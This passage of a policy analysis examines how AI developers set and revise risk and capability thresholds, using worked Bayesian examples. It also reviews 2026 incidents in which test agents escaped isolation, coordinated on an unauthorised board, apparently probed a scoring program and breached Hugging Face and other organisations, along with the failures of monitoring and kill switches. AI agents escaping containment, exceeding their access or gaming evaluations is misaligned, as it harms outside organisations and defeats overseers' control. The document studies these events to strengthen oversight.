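Near misses can shorten the wait for evidence. In the cyberattack model, about two attempts a year get past the first two steps (100 × 0.1 × 0.2), and most of those fail at the third. Suppose defenders can detect these attempts and record eight in two years. A prior with the strong prior's shape of 5 and a rate of 2.5 has an average of two attempts a year. The eight recorded attempts raise that average to (5 + 8) ÷ (2.5 + 2), or about 2.9 a year. Multiplying by the 5% chance of completing the third step and the 6.7% chance of extreme damage gives a yearly risk of 0.97%, almost at the threshold.

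The record now has 44% of the weight, compared with 4% when the analyst counted only successful attacks. But the 5% and the 6.7% still come from the model. If the standard deviation used for damage were 1.5 instead of 2, the chance of extreme damage would fall from 6.7% to 2.3%, and the risk would fall to about 0.3%. Counting more near misses would not correct an error in that standard deviation.

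The analyst also needs to adjust for under-reporting. If only half the successful attacks become known, two years of records contain as much information as one year of complete records, so the analyst should add one to β instead of two. With the weak prior, the risk would then be 1.7% after one reported attack and 0.6% after none.

The size of this correction may be a guess, and a large correction can affect the answer more than the incidents do. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents, which software had sorted by type. The study warns that raw counts would mislead, because the software misses some incidents and misclassifies others. For 16 of the 20 risks, nobody had directly measured how many incidents the software missed in one part of the data, so the study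 assumed that the software had found only about 1% of them and adjusted the estimates upwards.

### Priors that hardly move

A very low modelled rate can outweigh almost any record. Suppose an analyst in the 1960s had used Areva's figure of one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years as the prior for all reactors. Even with a shape of 0.5, a standard choice for an analyst who knows little beyond the average, β would be 700,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in the 20,551 reactor-years since then would raise the estimate only to one in 206,000 reactor-years, a thirtieth of the observed rate.

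The gamma distribution causes this problem because its fairly light tail gives almost no probability to rates far above the average. An analyst can avoid this by allowing for an error in the model from the start. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the expected rate is one in 10,000 (again with a shape of 0.5). After the three accidents, the chance that the model is wrong rises to 99%, and the combined estimate is about one in 7,400. The allowance for error hardly affects the estimate if no accidents happen, but lets it change quickly if they do.

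AI developers will need this kind of allowance most for harms they consider extremely unlikely. Without it, a developer could in good faith publish a prior that it calls weak and still be unable to learn from a disaster.

### From a risk threshold to a test score

The analyst sets a capability threshold by working backwards through the risk model to find the capability that would raise the risk to the limit.

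In the cyberattack model, suppose that a new AI system would help only with the third step, which attackers currently complete 5% of the time. If it raised their success rate to 7.5%, the result would be

100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.075 × 0.067 ≈ 1% a year

The capability threshold is therefore the test score that corresponds to a 7.5% success rate. Experts would have to estimate how scores relate to success rates, as they did in the malware study. Suppose they judge that a model scoring 40% on a hacking test would raise attackers' success rate to 6%, and one scoring 60% would raise it to 7.5%. A score of 60% would then trigger extra safeguards.

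The recorded evidence can move this trigger. If two years pass without an attack, the weak prior implies a lower attack rate, so AI could raise success at the third step to about 10% before the total risk reached 1%. With the strong prior and one attack, the limit would be 6.5%, which might correspond to a score of around 45%. With the weak prior and one attack, the risk is already above the threshold, so no new AI assistance would be acceptable until someone had reduced it. (These figures assume that the record raises or lowers the attack rate without changing the relative effect of AI.)

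In practice, the trigger should be lower than the calculated score. If scores rise by 10 points every three months and the safeguards take six months to build, work has to start at 40% for them to be ready by 60%. Experts may also disagree about the score. If some think 45% is already enough to reach the risk threshold, choosing 60% means accepting the risk that they are right.

The example limits total risk, but when a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit how much AI increases it. They recommend measuring that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Here the existing risk is 0.67%, so under a total limit of 1%, AI could add about a third of a percentage point. The baseline has to be stated explicitly, because it could include or exclude the effect of AI systems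 already in use.

### Pairing abilities with safeguards

A project can continue after a test score passes the trigger if safeguards reduce the risk enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of measurement to decide which safeguards are enough. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, is a proxy for danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month, shows how well the safeguards work. Developers set thresholds for these in pairs, so that reaching a given risk threshold requires a given level of control.

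The pair depends on how much risk the developer will tolerate. Given any two of the tolerated risk, the ability and the level of control, the risk model determines the third. In the cyberattack example, suppose safeguards stop some share of attackers from getting the AI's help, and the attackers they stop succeed at the third step 5% of the time, as before. The table shows the smallest share the safeguards must stop to keep the total risk within 1%.

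| Third-step success with the AI's help | Risk without safeguards | Share of attackers that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.0% | About 0% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 15% | 2.0% | 75% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 90% |

If the best available safeguards stop 80% of attackers, the developer can release a model that raises success to 15% but not one that raises it to 30%. Campos and colleagues expect developers to lack adequate safeguards often, because few exist for the most serious AI risks. In those cases, they want development to pause until adequate safeguards are available.

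They also treat the tolerated risk as a budget that a developer can divide among a model's abilities. A company that wants its model to be good at programming might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. This makes the trade-off visible, though it could let a company shift risk onto the people least able to object.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example of a complete rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect its weights to level 3 on the security scale of the research organisation RAND, to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage below 1%. The paper cautions that current methods can hardly support such precise links between ability and risk. A developer following this rule would have had little time to improve security before reaching the threshold, because by October 2025 the best AI in Murray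 and colleagues' cyber models already solved 55% of Cybench.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, similarly pairs capability thresholds with safeguards but gives no tolerated probability of harm. One cyber tier begins when a model has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must secure its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. METR notes that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and readers cannot work out whether they are without a stated risk tolerance.

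### Whether risk thresholds should decide

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in which risk thresholds help to set the capability thresholds that guide decisions. This has a precedent in American nuclear regulation, where officials use overall safety goals to decide whether all plants need a new safety requirement, and operators then follow the requirement.

One argument Koessler and colleagues make for risk thresholds is that they concern what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let developers put their effort where it prevents the most harm, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could do this without a threshold. The threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimate. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable only after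 building a model has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk it finds.

Risk thresholds also leave developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires a particular filter may soon be out of date. But regulators then have to check complicated risk estimates and may need to produce their own.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because no single organisation has all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weaknesses. A company working alone would have to guess how many people want to attack, and a government would have to guess how much a new model could help attackers.

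Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or prevent every harm. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can limit which harms count, as courts do when they decide who is responsible for an injury. They think the case for thresholds is strongest where a single event could do great damage and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held accountable.

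A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and choosing a favourable prior is one way to do so. One remedy is to have different people estimate different steps of an attack. Someone who estimates only the chance of obtaining a pathogen has less opportunity to steer the total. A company could still choose optimistic assessors for every step, so outside experts should take part too.

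Finally, people disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI, which is a reason to start the public debate early.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the threshold might have to tell its board or regulator, or run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the model offered substantial benefits.

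This is sensible when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But a company could call every inconvenient estimate unreliable, and the threshold would have no effect. It would help if each exception required a written explanation and approval from someone outside the team that built the model. The risk threshold would also remain useful as a check on outdated capability thresholds.

### How far developers have followed the advice

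Only three companies had published capability thresholds when the 2024 paper appeared. Many more have done so since, but companies have mostly not explained how much risk their thresholds allow. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that the thresholds were usually connected to risk only implicitly, and that it was often unclear how test results translated into probability and severity. They also could not tell whether equivalent tiers for different dangers meant similar levels of risk. A "High" rating for cyberattack might allow a hundred times as much expected harm as a "High" rating for biology, or the reverse.

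SaferAI's ratings lead to a similar conclusion. They judge companies against the approach of Campos and colleagues, most of whom also work at SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI was an exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind linked its capability thresholds to RAND security levels and gave reasons for each. But no company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

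OpenAI does not release a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The procedure sets out who decides but not how much risk may remain, so "sufficiently" could mean a remaining risk of 1% or 0.001%.

Microsoft's approach is closer to using risk models to choose capability tests. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), risk models cover the severity and likelihood of each scenario and the technical obstacles an attacker would face. Staff use those obstacles to choose early tests that can rule out some scenarios. In the cyberattack example, they might test whether an AI model helps with the third step, where 95% of the attackers who get that far fail.

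Developers have therefore adopted capability thresholds more readily than the risk thresholds meant to justify them. Without a risk tolerance, outsiders also cannot use the record of near misses to check the capability thresholds.

### When to rely on the model or the record

The relative weight given to recorded near misses and modelled risk should depend on the harm and the system. A rate estimated from 25 recorded events would typically be off by about 20% through chance alone, which is small compared with experts' disagreements about AI. With one event, the typical error is as large as the rate itself, so the model should get more weight.

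Older records can also help set the prior for a new system. Suppose an AI agent caused four incidents in 1,000 system-years, and an analyst thinks its successor is similar enough for each old year to count as a quarter of a new one. The prior for the successor would have a shape of 1 and a rate of 250 system-years. If the successor has much wider access or behaves differently in tests, the analyst should give the old record even less weight.

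The conditions can conflict. A chatbot may have billions of recorded conversations that provide no direct evidence about engineered epidemics. A developer could use those conversations to estimate how often the chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, and a risk model to estimate how often those instructions would lead to an attack.

| Condition | Rely mainly on the model | Rely mainly on the record | Combine both |
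|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Too little use for events or near misses to be likely | Enough use for dozens of relevant events | A few events, or many near misses |
| Stability of the technology | A new design, or an old one with new powers | The same system in the same conditions | A new version that shares much with the old one |
| Severity | Harm too rare or too great to wait for | Frequent harm of limited size | Severe harm that follows from common, smaller failures |
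| Reporting quality | Voluntary reports, with an unknown share missing | Nearly complete reports, with exposure figures | Incomplete reports, with a known share missing |

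## Revising thresholds after an incident: the cases of 2026

After an incident, a developer can lower the amount of risk it accepts, raise its estimate of the risk, or add safeguards. Suppose a company accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and after an incident it raises its estimate of the chance to one in 2,000. It then needs safeguards that cut the risk by 80% to get back to the limit. The limit can stay the same, because the company has learned how likely the disaster is, not how much harm people should accept.

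In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies added safeguards, and OpenAI admitted that it had misjudged a model's abilities. There is little sign that either company changed a published threshold in response.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents got round the controls that isolated them, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the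 attack in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This was an incident for Hugging Face, because intruders got into its systems, but a near miss when measured against the harms in OpenAI's legal framework (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage). Hundreds of agents had escaped, coordinated and broken into a real company, all plausible early steps towards a much larger disaster. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage.

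Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor method, an analyst would estimate only the chance that the remaining steps to a disaster would follow the incident. Experts might put that chance anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000, but they would no longer have to guess whether agents could get as far as they did in the incident.

Sources differ on the number of such events. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed six more and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts may use different definitions. For the same number of runs, counting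 seven events instead of 80 gives a rate less than a tenth as high.

### OpenAI's changes in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. Constantin attributes the decision to the breach and to the finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

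According to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), OpenAI had already paused some work on models that could run code or reach the internet. It then added stronger isolation and continuous security testing. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

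OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach therefore exposed a mistaken capability estimate, which had also led OpenAI to leave the model unmonitored. As with the linked steps in the cyberattack example, a risk model that treated these two failures as independent would underestimate the probability of both occurring together.

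OpenAI's new monitoring examines the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. In August, OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That rule still relied on OpenAI judging a model's abilities correctly. According to Business Today, the company has since extended monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, so the safeguard depends less on that judgement.

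### A second escape and a replay of the first

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's improvements to test security after July had proved insufficient.

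OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Chinese technology site also describes a "Control Room" that OpenAI built to intervene faster, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a way to shut down their own experiment.

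OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on a recording of the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff would have had plenty of time to intervene if someone had answered the alert and been able to shut the agents down.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the July attack when it expanded the monitoring, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it. Even if both were fair tests, two detections are weak evidence of a high detection rate. A system that catches only 22% of escapes would have about a 5% chance of catching both (0.22 × 0.22). To show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 95% of escapes, OpenAI would need it to catch 59 in a row.

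OpenAI can collect evidence of how well its monitoring works by staging escapes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continually trying to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are not supposed to contact. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company has also tested its monitoring on simulated incidents in which agents try to evade or disable it. If OpenAI published how many attempts it staged and how many its monitors caught, outsiders could work out how much confidence the monitoring deserves.

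### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI raised Astra to its highest cyber rating in the same summer, but because of evaluations of what the model could do. In August, the company said that it could not rule out critical capabilities, based on preliminary evaluations. It also said that Astra had taken no part in the attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* bases the final rating on further evidence and additional evaluations.

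InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks that exploited them. This is close to OpenAI's definition of a Critical model.

Scores on standard tests were less consistent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but 42% on another, where Sol scored 30%. Someone who saw only the second pair of scores might have thought that progress was gradual.

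The rating therefore appears to rest on capability evaluations. Other models carried out the breach, so it could not be direct evidence of Astra's abilities. It did affect Astra's training, part of which OpenAI interrupted after the attack, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on unintended communication between agents, which had helped the July attackers coordinate.

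Astra's capability tests show that it can find and exploit flaws when experts ask it to. They don't show whether it would break into a company that nobody had asked it to attack, as other models did in July. A Critical rating covers only a model's abilities, not how often it attempts something forbidden.

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating. It restricted access to the model's cyber abilities and said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had moved the model into a higher tier without changing the tier's definition.

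### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The break-ins happened during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

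These cases were incidents for the three organisations, but they count as near misses when the threshold is for catastrophe, as does the attack on Hugging Face. They also show that events can be recorded late. Until Anthropic looked for such cases, anyone estimating the rate from known events would have counted none between April and July.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These changes reduced exposure because running fewer dangerous tests gave agents fewer chances to escape, but they did not make an escape less likely in any given test.

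Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it had decided to do so independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and misalignment risk "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, released in September. It disclosed the breaches between the two releases, so they could explain the higher rating. But the timing does not establish this, because the cards cover different models and name the risk differently. Anthropic could settle the question by rating Opus 5 again with what it learned over the summer. If Opus 5 were now rated "low", the new evidence would explain at least part of the change, but if the rating stayed "very low", the difference would lie in the newer model.

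### Whether any threshold moved

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. The newest public version seems to be the one from April 2025, which the company introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes those practices in more detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier models train without live internet access. They get wider access once employees start using them for practical work, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and held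 back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Requiring stronger evidence can stop a model even if the threshold stays the same. For example, a developer might require the upper end of the model's estimated risk, not just the central estimate, to be below the limit. Without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell how much stricter OpenAI's new standard is.

| Event | Published threshold | Estimate of risk or capability | Safeguards |
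|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No known change | OpenAI found that it had underestimated a model | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and training pauses |
| September escape | No known change | Isolation proved weaker than OpenAI had assumed | An 11-day halt to training and evaluation |
| Tests of Astra | No known change | OpenAI raised its cyber rating to Critical | Tighter security and restricted access to cyber abilities |
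| Anthropic's three breaches | No known change | Unclear | A halt to external cyber tests and a pause in riskier training |

In practice, OpenAI lowered one capability threshold, the level at which a model needs safeguards during development. Its 2025 framework required them for any Critical model, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra. It required its new monitoring during training for every model at Sol's level or above, including models below Critical.

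Either of two faults could justify that change. The framework's threshold for requiring safeguards during development may have been too high, in which case OpenAI should lower it. Or the threshold may have been right but OpenAI's tests failed to show that the July models had reached it, in which case OpenAI needs better tests. Pachocki's account suggests that the tests were at fault, but a lower threshold would also give some protection if tests underestimate a model again.

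### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It followed an essay by Pachocki on 22 November. He called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

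The first threshold would depend on how well developers can monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoQ reports that Astra's system card already records a substantial decline in how well the model's written reasoning shows what it is doing.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next in a passage, then

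perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. But developers divide text into pieces differently. If one company's model splits a passage into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, another company's model that splits it into 1,250 pieces and gives the whole passage the same probability will have a perplexity of 5.3.

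Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time. It calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

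Developers would need evidence that connects perplexity to monitoring, and monitoring to harm. Suppose monitors catch 99% of staged attempts to break the rules by models at one level of perplexity, and 90% at the next. They now miss 10% instead of 1%, so the same number of real attempts would lead to ten times as many undetected ones. A risk model could estimate how often an undetected attempt would cause a disaster. If developers also had a risk threshold, they could work out the perplexity level at which they must wait for better monitoring. OpenAI has proposed the measures but has not proposed what probability of harm to tolerate.

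The incidents of 2026 could help check estimates of modelled risk by showing how often agents try to escape and how often monitors notice. OpenAI, however, cites its September pause mainly to argue for common rules, because it stopped work without knowing whether its rivals were applying similar standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### A procedure for reviewing a threshold

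The responses to the 2026 incidents and the methods used in other industries suggest that a developer should review its thresholds whenever a safeguard that the risk estimate relied on fails, even if the failure did no harm. The September escape would qualify even though the model gained only limited access to the internet. A similar failure at another company should also prompt a review, as should a test result that reveals a serious underestimate of a model's abilities. The review should go ahead even if a test was misconfigured.

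Annual reviews would be too slow, because only ten weeks separated the July attack from the September escape, and OpenAI had substantially changed its safeguards in between. A developer could pause the affected work at once, decide within days whether the existing estimate still holds, and publish a full recalculation later.

Someone other than the team that ran the failed test should decide what happens next. OpenAI has an internal safety group that recommends safeguards, but its November post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with that group. That review should be required after an incident.

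Outside assessors can also check the developer's account. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.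 To review an incident, assessors would need to interview whoever noticed the problem first, even if the company had not chosen that person.

The review should then recalculate each part of the estimate that the event bears on. Suppose a developer had expected one escape every ten years, a 10% chance that its staff would fail to stop an escape before it reached another organisation, and a 1% chance that such a breach would cause a disaster. The yearly risk was

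0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

which is exactly at a limit of one in 10,000. The developer then has two escapes in a year, and one of them reaches another organisation. If the original escape rate carries the same weight as five years of records, the new rate is (0.5 + 2) ÷ (5 + 1), or about 0.42 a year. If the original 10% counts as one failure in ten escapes, it becomes two in 12, or 17%. Neither event provides much information about the final 1%, so that stays the same. The yearly risk is now about one in 1,440, seven times the limit.

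To get back to the limit without reducing the number of escapes, the developer would have to stop all but 2.4% of them from reaching another organisation. It could demonstrate this if its staff and systems stopped about 125 staged escapes in a row in time, provided that staged escapes resemble real ones. Work could resume once the new safeguards had passed such a test, so the length of a pause would depend on evidence. Two weeks might prove too short or longer than necessary.

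The risk threshold should usually stay the same after an incident. Lowering it because of an incident that has already raised the risk estimate would count the same evidence twice, and raising it so that work can resume would defeat its purpose. A developer might have good reason to change it if the incident revealed a kind of harm the threshold left out, or if the public turned out to accept less risk than the developer had assumed. Capability thresholds are different because they depend on the risk estimate. If models below a capability threshold have already caused the kind of event it was meant to prevent, the developer should lower the threshold or show that its tests had misjudged those models.

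The developer should publish the old and new estimates, any change to a threshold, and the reason for each. It should also describe which safeguards worked and how long each took. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, which would make these accounts easier to compare.

Some details will have to stay secret, since a full description of an escape could help someone repeat it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi describes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is a reasonable model. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Outsiders need the number of runs and the number of escapes to calculate a rate, and these numbers would rarely need to be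 removed.
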